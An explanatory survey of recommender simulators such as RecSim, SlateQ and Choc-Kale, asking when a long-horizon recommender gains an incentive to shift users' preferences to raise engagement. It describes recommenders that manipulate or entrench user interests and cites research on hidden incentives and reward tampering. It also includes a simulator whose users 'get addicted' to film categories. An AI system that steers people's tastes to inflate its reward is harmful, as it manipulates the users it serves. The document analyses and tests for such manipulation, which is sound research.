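# Recommender system simulators that model long-term user state

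## What must a simulated user contain before a recommender can manipulate it?

A recommender system is software that picks a few items, such as films, news posts, songs or products, for a particular person from a catalogue too large to browse. The items shown together form a slate. The operator records whether the person plays an item, buys it or ignores the whole slate. Clicks, watch time, likes and similar measurements are called engagement, which the recommender is usually trained to increase.

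A recommender simulator replaces the user with a program. The program receives slates (lists of recommended items), picks items and reacts, and in some simulators its interests change over time. Researchers use simulators to test recommenders when testing on real people would be slow, costly or risky. Most of the standard platforms date from 2018 to 2023 and are still in use. *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (2026), for example, lists RecSim NG and RecoGym among the environments that researchers have tested and used.

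Simulators can also be used to test recommenders for manipulation. Some tastes are easier to serve than others, so a recommender may get more engagement by shifting users towards those tastes than by serving the ones they already have. This gives the recommender a manipulation incentive. A test can reveal that incentive only if the simulated user's tastes can change in response to recommendations, and many simulated users have tastes that can't.

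### From the next click to the long run

A recommender's policy is the rule it uses to turn its record of a user into a slate. A myopic policy maximises only the immediate response, while a long-horizon policy maximises the sum of responses over many steps and may show a weaker item now if that leads to better responses later. The usual way to train a long-horizon policy is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and shifts towards the actions that led to higher total reward.

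Companies more often train recommenders towards long-term goals than have them plan over sequences of recommendations. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal of a new ranking model at Netflix as long-term member utility, a proxy for satisfaction and retention (whether and how soon a user comes back). The model pursues this goal through training examples weighted by several reward signals, without planning over sequences. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) argues that deployed reinforcement learning systems such as OneRec mostly align the recommender with a reward model and do not optimise long-term reward. The paper's own music recommender optimises reward over a whole listening session, where each track earns one point for a like plus a tenth of the fraction listened to.

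### The simulation loop

*RECSIM* (Ie, Hsu et al., 2019), the paper behind Google's simulator of that name, describes one turn of the exchange between a recommender and a simulated user. The simulator holds a user state, a set of variables such as interest in each topic, satisfaction and remaining time. The recommender may see some of these variables, and the rest make up the latent user state. The recommender uses the variables it can see to choose a slate from a list of candidate items.

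A choice model then takes the slate and the user's entire state, and gives the probability that the user picks each item, or none. In one common model, each probability is proportional to the exponential of the value the user puts on the item, so a user choosing between two items valued at 0.5 and 0.4 picks the first about 52 per cent of the time. The simulator draws a choice and a response, and passes both to the recommender, which may learn from them. Finally, a transition model computes the user's new state, and the next turn begins.

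The transition model matters most for manipulation. In its general form, it is a probability distribution p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, Aₜ, cₜ), in which the new user state zₜ depends on the old state zₜ₋₁, the slate Aₜ and the user's choice cₜ. If a designer leaves out both the slate and the choice, the user may still change, but only through exogenous drift, which is the same whatever the recommender does. The model must include the slate or the choice to produce an induced preference shift, which is a change in what the user wants that the recommendations cause. Ie and colleagues also allow for a "vacuous" transition model, under which the state never changes.

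### Recommendation as a Markov decision process

The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines it by six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition distribution T(s′ | s, a), a distribution of starting states, a reward function r(s, a) and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In recommendation, the state is the user's condition, the action is the slate and the reward is engagement. The best policy maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … . At γ = 0 only the next response counts, and as γ approaches 1 distant responses count almost as much as near ones.

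A real recommender cannot observe the user's state directly. The partially observed version of the process therefore adds a set of observations and an emission function, which gives the probability of each observation in each state. Ie and colleagues model each user as a separate partially observed process.

In practice the recommender works from a stand-in for the state. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give the example of a table of click counts by category and time window. Two students, Alice and Bob, have each clicked the same three articles on student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. The recommender's records for the two are identical, yet Alice is more likely to open the next article, which is on federal politics. The table doesn't record how interested each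 student is in politics, but the articles the recommender shows can still change that interest.

### What the logs leave out

Simulated users can be necessary even with a large log of real behavior, because the log holds responses only to what the old recommender showed. Li and colleagues report that Netflix members generate hundreds of billions of interaction events, but how those members would respond to a different policy is a "what if" question. Levine and colleagues place such questions at the core of learning from logged data.

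One way to answer is to reweight the log, multiplying each recorded reward by the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. As Matveev and colleagues explain, this is unbiased only if the old policy is known and sometimes took every action the new one would take. Even then, the weights can grow very large over several steps. Suppose the old policy showed a topic at random one time in ten, and the new policy always shows it. Only one session in a thousand opens with three showings in a row, and each of those sessions gets a weight of 1,000, which rises to ten billion after ten showings in a row.

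The other way is to fit a model of the users to the log. This is in effect a learned simulator, and it may be wrong about situations that rarely arose under the old policy. Ie and colleagues point out that systems built for immediate engagement are unlikely to have acted as a long-horizon policy would, so the log contains little of the data that a test for manipulation needs.

Experiments on live platforms avoid that gap but are hard to interpret. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes how a temporary boost to one category of content can leave engagement with it higher after the boost ends, even though the user's tastes haven't changed. The feed changes because the recommender has learned that it underestimated an existing interest. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that even large experiments on the influence of recommenders have produced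 opposite conclusions, and that simulations can explore the counterfactuals but rest on their own assumptions. Logs and experiments also don't record preferences directly. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, give this as a reason for testing in simulation, where the experimenter sets the preferences and therefore knows them.

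### Ten steps with two topics

In a simple example, a simulated user sees one item at a time, from topic A or topic B, for ten steps. An item from A always brings engagement of 0.5. An item from B brings 0.4 for the first three showings and 0.9 after that, because those showings increase the user's preference for B. Always showing A yields a total engagement of 10 × 0.5 = 5.0, while always showing B yields 3 × 0.4 + 7 × 0.9 = 7.5.

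| Policy | Engagement as it happens | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences after three exposures to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Always B | 7.5 | 4.0 | 9.0 |

A myopic policy compares 0.5 with 0.4 and shows A, and the comparison is the same at every later step. A long-horizon policy loses 0.1 on each of the first three steps and gains 0.4 on each of the other seven. It finishes 2.5 ahead, even though all ten of its recommendations were the worse option according to the user's initial preferences.

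Which column ought to count is a separate question. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process so that the person's reward function can change along with the state, and shows that different versions of the person may then disagree about which policy is best. The formal structure may not settle the disagreement. Many people would call the change an education if B is opera but not if B is conspiracy videos, although the arithmetic is the same. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) also stresses that changes caused by an algorithm are not bad in themselves. The term "manipulation incentive" here describes only the source of the extra reward, whether or not the change does harm.

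### Five conditions

The incentive is visible in this example because five things hold together:

1. The user has a preference state that lasts from one step to the next.
2. Recommendations change that state.
3. The reward depends on the changed state.
4. The optimiser looks far enough ahead to collect the gain.
5. The experimenter can read the preferences and compare them with a baseline.

A simulated user must have a preference that lasts from one step to the next. If the simulator drew a fresh user at every step, B would stay at 0.4 and always showing A would be optimal. Realistic clicks are not evidence that a simulated user has a lasting preference. *Beyond Action Imitation* (2026) describes RecSim, Virtual Taobao, RecoGym and KuaiSim as modelling observable actions such as clicks, skips and purchases while giving limited insight into the decisions behind them.

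The lasting variable also has to be a preference, meaning how much the user values one kind of item against another. Satisfaction is the user's overall opinion of the service, and it can raise or lower their response to every item. Fatigue is a loss of interest in something the user has had too much of lately, and it passes with rest. Habit makes a user repeat a choice without valuing it any more than before. Any of these can change the click rate. For example, a user who had tired of B and then recovered would produce the same jump from 0.4 to 0.9 as one who had come to value it more. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) treats preference shifts and boredom as separate dynamics.

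A simulated user may need more than one kind of preference. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) separates short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values, all of which can change and can conflict with one another. By that division, the number attached to topic B represents a short-term want. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their 2022 model, where "preferences" means whatever drives behaviour at the moment.

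**Recommendations that change the user's interests.** Suppose instead that the user's interest in B rises to 0.9 after the third step whatever the recommender shows, perhaps because B is a sport and its season has begun. A myopic policy that tracks current interest shows A three times and B seven times and earns 1.5 + 6.3 = 7.8, the most that any policy can earn. The user ends with the same interests as when recommendations caused the shift, but here the recommender had nothing to gain by causing it. The two cases cannot be distinguished by comparing the user's interests before and after.

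Kasirzadeh and Evans propose testing whether a policy exploits the user's changeability by repeating the same learning process in a world where recommendations have no effect on preferences, then checking whether the resulting policy differs. In the original example, the policy switches from B to A when that effect is removed, so the original policy does exploit it. Krueger and colleagues add that a recommender can earn the same reward by driving away users who are hard to predict, which changes the audience rather than any one person. A simulator can capture this only if its users can leave.

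**The reward must follow the change in the user's preferences.** Engagement meets this condition almost by definition, because clicks reflect the user's current preferences. If the operator scored every item by a frozen record of initial preferences, always showing B would earn 4.0 and the incentive to manipulate would vanish. This fix does not always work, though. Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that maximises reward under his initial preferences pushes him into that life and keeps him there.

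**The horizon must be long enough.** Over three steps, B earns 1.2 and A earns 1.5. Over four, B earns 2.1 and A earns 2.0, so the incentive to manipulate appears at a horizon of four steps. With discounting over the full ten steps, it appears once the discount factor γ exceeds about 0.59. Matveev and colleagues use 0.9. Carroll and colleagues (2024) prove a general version for users who have two possible preference states and cannot return from the second. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best obtainable without it, causing the change is optimal over a sufficiently long horizon.

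A myopic policy can still do harm by recommending clickbait, which gets clicks immediately but erodes the user's trust later. A policy with a longer horizon avoids this harm. A policy's horizon can also be longer than it appears. Krueger and colleagues took learners meant to optimise only immediate reward and trained them with population-based training, which periodically replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. This outer loop selected for effects on the future that the learners were not meant to pursue.

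They therefore distinguish between an incentive that is present, one that a learner could discover, and one that the learner acts on. In the two-topic example, a learner that never happens to try B three times will look harmless, so the absence of manipulation by a weak learner is poor evidence that the environment contains no incentive to manipulate.

Measuring manipulation requires access to the simulated user's preferences and a baseline for comparison. Engagement alone ranks always showing B first and doesn't reveal any harm. The loss appears only when someone inspects the simulated user's state and scores the same items by other preferences. The size of the induced shift also depends on the baseline. The 2024 paper compares against a policy that does nothing, while the 2022 paper uses a random recommender and calls the resulting change the natural preference shift. With no recommendations,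 the two-topic user's interest in B stays at 0.4. A random recommender that shows A and B equally often gives about 95 per cent of users their third exposure to B within the ten steps, typically around the sixth. The policy that always shows B therefore causes the entire change when compared with no recommendations, but mostly brings it forward by three steps when compared with the random recommender.

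## How does RecSim build a user, and can that user's interests change?

RecSim, which Google released in 2019, is a toolkit for building simulated users, and whoever configures it decides whether recommendations can change a user's interests. The paper that introduced it describes one environment where users keep the same interests for a whole session and another, called interest evolution, where each item a user consumes raises or lowers their interest in its topic. Long-horizon recommenders outperform myopic ones in the second environment, but the published results don't show whether they do so by changing users' interests or by showing them better items.

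### The parts of a RecSim environment

A RecSim "document" is any item that a recommender can show, such as a video or a news article. A document model generates the candidates, each with features such as topic, length and quality. At the start of each session, a user model draws a new user from a distribution that the designer sets. The designer also decides who can observe each feature of a user or a document. For example, a document's quality may be visible to the recommender in advance but to the user only after consuming the document. The environment's other components are a choice model and a transition model.

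A central program, the simulator, carries information between these parts and the recommender. Ie and colleagues divide each turn into six steps. The simulator gathers the user's state and the candidates, shows the recommender the information it is allowed to observe, receives a slate, passes the slate to the choice model, draws a response, and reports that response to the user model and the recommender.

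The turns repeat until the session reaches a fixed length or the user reaches an end point, such as running out of time. The original release simulates users one after another, and nothing that happens to one user affects the next. Ie and colleagues added classes for multi-user environments in December 2019.

Together these steps give every possible session a probability. Let z stand for the user's state, D for the candidates, A for the slate, c for the choice, o for what the recommender observes about the user, and H for the history so far. Each turn t then contributes five factors:

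p(Dₜ) · p(Aₜ | Dₜ, Hₜ₋₁) · p(cₜ | Aₜ, zₜ₋₁) · p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, Aₜ, cₜ) · p(oₜ | zₜ)

The environment draws candidates, and the recommender picks a slate using the history. The user chooses according to their state after the previous turn. That state then changes, and the new state produces the next observation. Multiplying the probabilities of these steps over all turns, along with terms for the starting state, slate and choice, gives the probability of a session with a particular sequence of user states. The recommender can't observe those states, so Ie and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the sequences that could have produced the same observations.

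The recommender controls only the second factor, the choice of slate. Training changes how it makes that choice and leaves the other four factors as the designer wrote them. The recommender can therefore influence the user's interests only through the fourth factor, the transition model. If it learns to manipulate the user, it has found slates that, under the designer's transition model, move the user's state in a direction that increases its reward.

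### Choosing from a slate

RecSim comes with two main choice models. Its companion paper, *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019), explains both. The paper also introduces SlateQ, an algorithm for recommending slates, and tests it on the interest-evolution users.

The first choice model, the multinomial logit, is the exponential rule introduced earlier. If the user values item j at u(j), the probability of picking it from slate A is

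P(j | A) = exp(u(j)) / Σₗ exp(u(l)),

where the sum runs over everything on the slate. A more general version replaces the exponential with any positive score v(j). Every slate also includes a null item, which stands for picking nothing.

A recommender can use this model to steer a user without changing the user's tastes. In an example from the SlateQ paper, item a has a score of 2 and a long-term value of 0.8 to the recommender. Items b₁ and b₂ each have a score of 1 and a long-term value of 1, and the null item has a score of 1 and a value of 0. With a slate of a and b₁, the user picks a with probability 1/2 and b₁ with probability 1/4, for an expected value of 0.65. A slate of b₁ and b₂ has an expected value of 0.67. The best slate therefore leaves out the item the user is most likely to pick, even though the probability that the user picks nothing rises from 1/4 to 1/3.

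The logit model ignores the order of the slate. The other model, the cascade, represents a user who looks at items from the top down and stops at the first one they select, so an item's position affects its chance of being selected. In the exponential version that Ie, Jain and colleagues used, the probability of inspecting an item falls by 35 per cent with each place down the slate.

Neither model alters the user, but both matter for manipulation because an interest-evolution user's interests change only after the user consumes something. To change an interest, the recommender must first get the user to pick the right item.

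### Users with fixed interests

In the first case study in the RecSim paper, the recommender shows users one document at a time and can neither see nor change their interests. Each user has a fixed interest in each topic, and each document has one topic and a quality. The chance of a click depends on the sum of the user's interest in the document's topic and the document's quality. Interest counts for more than quality in the "high affinity" version, and the two count about equally in the "low affinity" version.

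Ie and colleagues compared five recommenders by their average click rates:

| Recommender | Low topic affinity | High topic affinity |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.86% | 14.97% |
| Greedy | 9.59% | 17.56% |
| Tabular Q-learning | 8.24% | 20.16% |
| Full-slate Q-learning | 9.64% | 23.28% |
| UCB1 | 9.76% | 25.17% |

The greedy recommender has access to the choice model and the average user's interests, and shows the items that user would be most likely to click. Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. The tabular version stores its estimates in a table, and the full-slate version uses a neural network that treats each slate as one action. UCB1 counts clicks for each topic and gives a bonus to topics it has rarely tried.

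When affinity is high, UCB1 gets 43 per cent more clicks than the greedy recommender. It gives up some early clicks to learn what each user likes, then shows them more of it. When affinity is low, learning a user's interests helps less, and the advantage shrinks to about 2 per cent. Users' interests are fixed, so the high-affinity result shows that a recommender that looks ahead can beat a short-sighted one by a wide margin without manipulating anyone.

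### The SlateQ user

The interest-evolution environment rules out that explanation because the recommender can fully observe the user's interests. Ie, Jain and colleagues acknowledge that interests are normally hidden, but they made them visible so they could focus on studying how their methods "learn to influence user interests" and improve the quality of what users consume.

Each simulated user has an interest score for each of 20 topics, from −1 (completely uninterested) to 1 (fully interested). The simulator draws each starting score independently and at random from the whole range. Each document belongs to one topic, and its quality varies around that topic's average. Fourteen topics are low quality, with averages spread evenly from −3 to 0, and six are high quality, with averages from 0 to 3. On each turn, the recommender picks a slate of three documents from ten candidates. It has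 access to the quality of every candidate, but the user sees only the topics before choosing and learns a document's quality by consuming it.

The user starts with a time budget of 200 units. Each consumed document takes 4 units, less a bonus of

b = (0.9 / 3.4) × 4 × S,

where S is the user's satisfaction with the document. If the user picks nothing, the turn costs 0.5 units. The session ends when the budget runs out. In general, S can mix the user's interest in the topic with the quality of the document:

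S = (1 − α) × interest + α × quality

Ie, Jain and colleagues set α to 1, so satisfaction depends on quality alone. Interest affects only which document the user picks.

A document of quality 3 therefore uses only about 0.8 units of the budget, while one of quality −3 uses about 7.2. If a user picked something on every turn, 200 units would last for about 240 documents of quality 3 but only 28 of quality −3. A recommender that earns a fixed reward for each document consumed therefore earns far more in total when users consume high-quality ones. It can encourage this by filling slates with them, or by increasing the user's interest in high-quality topics, which makes the user more likely to pick them.

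In the second method's equations, "quality" is whatever makes a session last longer. Ie, Jain and colleagues define it as a document's attractiveness to the average user, regardless of topic, and count higher average quality as a success. The word makes the method sound benign, but the same numbers could describe documentaries that people are glad to have watched or videos that they find hard to stop watching. A recommender gains from moving users towards the six high-quality topics in the same way that the recommender in the earlier two-topic example gained from moving its user towards topic B.

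### How an interest moves

After the user consumes a document, their interest in its topic goes up or down by a step Δ. If the current interest is I, it goes up with probability (1 + I)/2 and down with probability (1 − I)/2. For example, a user whose interest is 0.5 has a 75 per cent chance of becoming more interested.

The size of the step is harder to pin down, because the paper's formula doesn't match its own description. In words, Ie, Jain and colleagues describe a step that covers a fraction y of the distance to the end of the scale, so that strong interests change less than neutral ones. They set y to 0.3. This corresponds to Δ = y(1 − |I|). The printed formula, which also appears in the RecSim paper, is

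Δ = (−y|I| + y) · −I.

This formula has the wrong sign for positive interests. At I = 0.5 it gives −0.075, so it lowers an interest that should increase. It is also wrong at the middle of the scale, where it gives 0, so a neutral interest would never change.

The released environment appears to follow a third rule. In the tutorial for RecSim (2019), Google identifies the "Interest Evolution" environment in the package as the one from the SlateQ experiments. Garg, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Batch-Constrained Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Session-based Recommendation*, ran that environment with its default settings and wrote out its update as

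Δ = y(1 − |I|)(1 − I), with y = 0.3.

The printed formula is the same expression with a "1" missing before the final "−I", which suggests a misprint.

The average effect of consuming a document follows directly from the probabilities. The interest rises by Δ with probability (1 + I)/2 and falls by Δ with probability (1 − I)/2, so the expected move is

Δ(1 + I)/2 − Δ(1 − I)/2 = ΔI.

With the step that the paper describes in words, the average change in interest is y(1 − |I|)I, which always has the same sign as I. Consuming a document on a topic therefore makes a user, on average, like the topic more if they already liked it and dislike it more if they already disliked it. Garg and colleagues' rule has the same property but treats likes and dislikes unequally.

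| Version of the rule | Average move from −0.5 | Average move from 0 | Average move from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed formula | −0.038 | 0, with no movement | −0.038 |
| Description in words | −0.075 | 0, by steps of 0.3 up or down | +0.075 |
| Released environment, according to Garg and colleagues | −0.113 | 0, by steps of 0.3 up or down | +0.038 |

Under the released rule, a dislike of −0.5 deepens three times as fast as a liking of 0.5 grows. Yet Eugene Ie, Vihan Jain and colleagues describe the changes as slightly biased towards greater interest. That bias can only come from users' choices. Users mostly pick topics they already like, and those interests tend to rise.

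Recommendations can change this user's interests, but the recommender can't move an interest in any direction. Its most reliable method is to find a high-quality topic that the user already likes a little and get them to consume more of it. Converting a user who dislikes a topic is much harder. Under the released rule, a user who starts at −0.5 needs two increases in a row to reach neutral, which happens about 9 per cent of the time even if they consume two documents on that topic. Interests don't fade, so the user's interest in a topic they never consume stays the same. In RecSim NG, the successor that Mladenov and Hsu (2021) describe, interests instead move towards good items and away from bad ones.

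These changes are also very fast. One document can move a neutral interest by 0.3, or 15 per cent of the full scale. But in the RecSim paper, Ie and colleagues cite evidence from advertising and YouTube that some hidden features of real users change slowly, over months in the case of advertising. They cover slow change in a separate case study, the Choc-Kale environment, where satisfaction changes rather than interest.

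### What SlateQ gained

Reinforcement learning is difficult with slates because the number of possible slates grows so quickly. Even with one document from each of 20 topics, there are 1,140 different slates of three. SlateQ avoids learning a separate value for each one. It estimates the long-term value of each item, given that the user picks it, and computes the value of a slate as

Q(s, A) = Σᵢ P(i | s, A) × Q(s, i),

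where s is the user's state and P comes from the choice model. This works if the user picks at most one item and if both the reward and the next state depend only on that pick. Items that the user sees but doesn't consume can't influence them. This rules out, for example, headlines that change someone's views without a click. Ie, Jain and colleagues list models in which unconsumed items do affect the user as future work.

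They trained each learning method for 300,000 steps and tested it on 5,000 simulated users. Average return measures total engagement per session, and average quality measures the quality of the documents consumed.

| Recommender | Average return | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 159.2 | −0.593 |
| Myopic | 166.3 | −0.543 |
| SlateQ with SARSA | 172.1 | −0.388 |
| SlateQ with Q-learning | 174.6 | −0.306 |

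SARSA is similar to Q-learning but more conservative. It estimates the value of continuing with the current policy, whereas Q-learning estimates the value of making the best choice at every later step. The figures are for the best-performing version of each method. The best version of Q-learning computed the exact best slate in both training and use. It beat the random recommender by 15.4 points, compared with 7.1 for the myopic recommender.

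SlateQ still had an advantage when Ie, Jain and colleagues replaced the logit users with cascade users but kept the logit model in SlateQ. In that test, the random recommender averaged 159.9, the myopic one 163.6 and the best version of SlateQ 167.6.

### Better items or changed users?

The RecSim paper describes these users' interests as shifting to higher-quality topics when the recommender correctly identifies the topics with more long-term value, but neither paper reports the users' interests at the end of a session. The SlateQ results consist of returns and average quality. These could both rise because the recommender put better documents in front of users who stayed much the same, or because it changed the users so that they picked better documents from the slates.

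By calculation, a document uses about 4.57 units of the time budget at the average quality the myopic recommender achieved, and about 4.32 at the average for the best version of SlateQ. That difference alone would let a user consume nearly 6 per cent more documents, and the return rose by 5 per cent. The gain therefore came from longer sessions, with no sign that users clicked on a larger share of the slates. The reward doesn't seem to have come mainly from making users keener on whatever they were shown.

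Better slates alone could explain the higher quality. The random recommender's average quality was almost exactly −0.6, the average across all 20 topics, which suggests that documents were spread evenly over the topics. If so, ten candidates would include three from high-quality topics on average, enough to fill a slate. Even if users' interests never changed, a recommender could raise average quality above zero by choosing better documents, and the best version of SlateQ reached only −0.306.

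That figure also limits how much the users' interests can have changed. If consumption was spread evenly within the high-quality and low-quality groups, the share of documents from high-quality topics rose from about 30 per cent under the random recommender to about 40 per cent under SlateQ. Most of what users consumed still came from low-quality topics, so SlateQ can't have shifted their interests completely to high-quality ones, though a smaller shift remains possible.

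Another comparison in the paper shows why average quality is a poor substitute for measuring interests. Jain and colleagues trained a full-slate Q-learner that treated every slate as a separate action. Its users consumed slightly better documents than users of a SARSA version of SlateQ did, with an average quality of −0.507 against −0.534, but the Q-learner earned a lower return, 164.2 against 170.7. They attribute the lower return to a poor trade-off between quality and the user's interests. A recommender can raise quality by showing good documents on topics that people don't care about, and those people will then skip more slates.

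Two tests that Ie, Jain and colleagues do not report would show whether SlateQ raises its return by changing users' interests. The simulator already holds each user's interests, so an experimenter could save them at the start and end of every session and compare the changes under SlateQ with those under the random recommender. The experimenter could also set y to 0, which freezes interests under all three versions of the update rule, and train SlateQ again. If the return stayed near 174.6, changing users' interests would have contributed little to it.

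### The test on YouTube

Ie, Jain and colleagues also tested SlateQ on a small fraction of YouTube's users for three weeks. They replaced the production system's prediction of immediate engagement with an estimate of cumulative engagement over multiple days. The new model had the same inputs and network structure as the old one, so any difference probably came from the longer horizon. They trained it with a version of SARSA on pairs of consecutive visits to the YouTube start page.

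Users who received the new recommendations spent more time engaged than the control group, and the difference was statistically significant throughout the test. More of their engagement also came from items near the top of the slate. This is good evidence that a longer horizon can increase engagement among real people, but we learn less about how, because the reported measures cover only engagement over time and by position. They don't include whether people's interests changed or whether they were glad of the extra time.

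### Stylised users as test beds

Ie and colleagues describe the RecSim users as stylised models that isolate particular aspects of behaviour and were never meant to be realistic. They don't expect anyone to deploy a policy trained on these users, and they advise against using the environments as benchmarks, except for research on the specific effects that each environment was built to show.

Other researchers have nevertheless used them as general test beds. *A Load Balanced Recommendation Approach* (2021) reuses the SlateQ settings, including the budget bonus and changing interests, to evaluate a different kind of recommender. Garg and colleagues used the interest-evolution environment to test learning from logged data, and mainly reported click rates and the variety of items recommended. *FedSlate* (2024) uses RecSim to simulate people who divide their time between two platforms, with SlateQ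 as the baseline. In studies like these, an algorithm could score well partly by entrenching users' interests, and click rates or returns wouldn't reveal it.

RecSim depends on TensorFlow 1.15, the last release in a discontinued series of Google's machine-learning library. In February 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, listed the last change to RecSim's code as January 2022.

RecSim's design allows recommendations to influence users much more strongly than in the SlateQ user model. *Optimized Recommender Systems with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a film recommender built on RecSim whose users "slowly get addicted to certain movie categories". Their affinity for those categories rises a little after they interact with a film. Unlike the SlateQ user, who might come to dislike a topic after consuming it, these users can only grow more attached to the addictive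 categories. The recommender's reward depends on users' ratings, which depend partly on their affinity, so showing the addictive categories early can increase later rewards.

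## What does a satisfaction variable capture that a preference does not?

Satisfaction affects a user's response to every item alike, whereas a preference makes the user respond better to some kinds of item than others. Choc-Kale, a slow-changing environment from *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues, 2019), has a satisfaction variable but no preference that can change. There, a recommender that looks only at the next response does very badly, but a long-horizon recommender has little to gain from manipulation. The experiments show that learning algorithms often miss the long-term gain available.

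### Chocolate, kale and exposure

The model has two kinds of item. "Chocolate" stands for provocative or distracting content that gets high engagement now but gradually lowers the user's satisfaction. "Kale" gets less engagement now but gradually raises satisfaction. At each step, the recommender shows one item and the user engages with it to some degree.

The user's state rests on a running score called net positive exposure, p. Kale adds 1 to it and chocolate subtracts 1, after the old score has shrunk by a discount β:

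pₜ₊₁ = βpₜ + 1 after kale, and pₜ₊₁ = βpₜ − 1 after chocolate.

In the main experiments β is 0.9, so each recommendation loses a tenth of its remaining weight at every step and p always stays between −10 and 10. A logistic curve turns exposure into satisfaction, s:

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−τp)).

The sensitivity τ, here 0.25, sets how steep the curve is. Satisfaction is 0.5 when exposure is 0 and changes fastest around that point, so a change in exposure has little effect on the satisfaction of a user who is already very satisfied or very dissatisfied. Mladenov and colleagues chose this shape because it resembles learning curves from psychology and the gradual responses that Google had measured in advertising and on YouTube.

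Engagement is then a random draw with a mean of s × μ and a standard deviation of 0.5, where μ is 8 for chocolate and 2 for kale. A new user with an exposure of 0 has a satisfaction of 0.50, so chocolate brings an average engagement of 4 and kale brings 1. One chocolate item lowers satisfaction to 0.44, so the next brings 3.5 on average. If the recommender keeps showing chocolate, the ninth item brings 1.55, slightly less than the ninth item would if the recommender had shown only kale. Total engagement from chocolate still stays ahead for about two dozen items because its early lead is so large.

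### Long-run engagement

If a share π of the recommendations is chocolate, average exposure settles at 10 × (1 − 2π). The long-run engagement per step is the satisfaction at that average exposure multiplied by the average appeal of the items, 2 + 6π.

| Share of chocolate | Average exposure | Satisfaction | Engagement per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.92 | 1.85 |
| One third | 3.3 | 0.70 | 2.79 |
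| Half | 0 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| Two thirds | −3.3 | 0.30 | 1.82 |
| All | −10 | 0.08 | 0.61 |

The peak is close to one third. These figures ignore how exposure varies from step to step, and a recommender can use that variation. A fixed rotation of one chocolate item and two kale items earns about 2.86, because the chocolate always arrives when satisfaction is highest.

A myopic policy compares 8s with 2s, so it picks chocolate at every level of satisfaction. It ends up with 0.61 per step, less than a quarter of what the best mix gets, and with a user who hardly responds to anything.

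### Why there is little to manipulate

Satisfaction multiplies this user's engagement with chocolate and kale by the same factor, so it can't change which one engages the user more. Chocolate engages the user four times as much as kale on the first day, and still does after a thousand items. In the earlier two-topic example, the recommender did better because topic B overtook topic A. A satisfaction variable would have multiplied the user's responses to both topics by the same amount and left A ahead.

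The recommender influences the Choc-Kale user, and its reward depends on that influence, but it can change only the user's overall responsiveness, which it increases by showing more of what satisfies them. Maximising engagement still differs a little from maximising satisfaction. The mix that maximises engagement holds satisfaction at about 0.70, while showing only kale would bring it to 0.92, so a recommender rewarded for engagement produces roughly a quarter less satisfaction than it could.

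The distinction affects how an experimenter should look for manipulation. Suppose an experimenter ran Kasirzadeh and Evans's test, which retrains the recommender on users whose preferences it can't change, but froze the Choc-Kale user's entire state. With satisfaction fixed at 0.5, kale would have no lasting benefit, and the recommender would switch from a mix to pure chocolate. This large change could be mistaken for evidence of manipulation, when the original policy had only made use of the user's capacity to be pleased. The test is valid only if it freezes preferences and lets satisfaction change. For the same reason, scoring items by the user's initial state, which removed the incentive to manipulate in the two-topic example, would here remove the incentive to look after the user.

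A simulator could instead give the user a separate satisfaction score for each kind of item. If consuming chocolate changed only the response to chocolate, and consuming kale changed only the response to kale, the two scores could diverge enough to reverse the user's ranking of the two foods. Each score would then work as a preference, even if the designer called it satisfaction.

The model also assumes that a dissatisfied user engages less, on average, with any given item, so a recommender that maximises engagement for long enough has to take satisfaction into account. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models people whose preferences are inconsistent, and who may spend long sessions on a platform while getting very little out of them. Choc-Kale cannot represent such users, so it is poorly suited to studying compulsive use, a common worry about recommenders.

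Satisfaction variables remain common in work on long-term engagement. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024), a theoretical study, assumes a similar trade-off. Each piece of content has an expected revenue and an effect on satisfaction, and the two are linearly related, possibly with a negative slope. Real platforms cannot observe satisfaction directly. In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2025) treat measuring it as a research problem in its own right and use surveys to help shape the recommender's reward.

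### The version in RecSim's tutorial

RecSim's *Developing an Environment* (2019), a tutorial on building simulated users, extends the model to slates. Each document has a "kaleness" k between 0 (pure chocolate) and 1 (pure kale), and the recommender shows three documents out of ten. The user picks one with a probability proportional to exp(1 − k). A user offered one pure chocolate document and one pure kale document picks the chocolate 73 per cent of the time. Satisfaction doesn't appear in this rule, so satisfied and dissatisfied users choose in the same way.

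Satisfaction does affect how long users then engage. The tutorial's code multiplies mean log engagement by satisfaction, whereas the original model multiplies engagement itself. Chocolate's lead over kale therefore narrows as satisfaction falls, but never reverses. Sessions have a fixed length, so an unhappy user engages less but doesn't leave.

The tutorial's formula and code appear to disagree about which items are good for the user. The text gives the exposure update as

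β × exposure + 2(k − ½) + noise,

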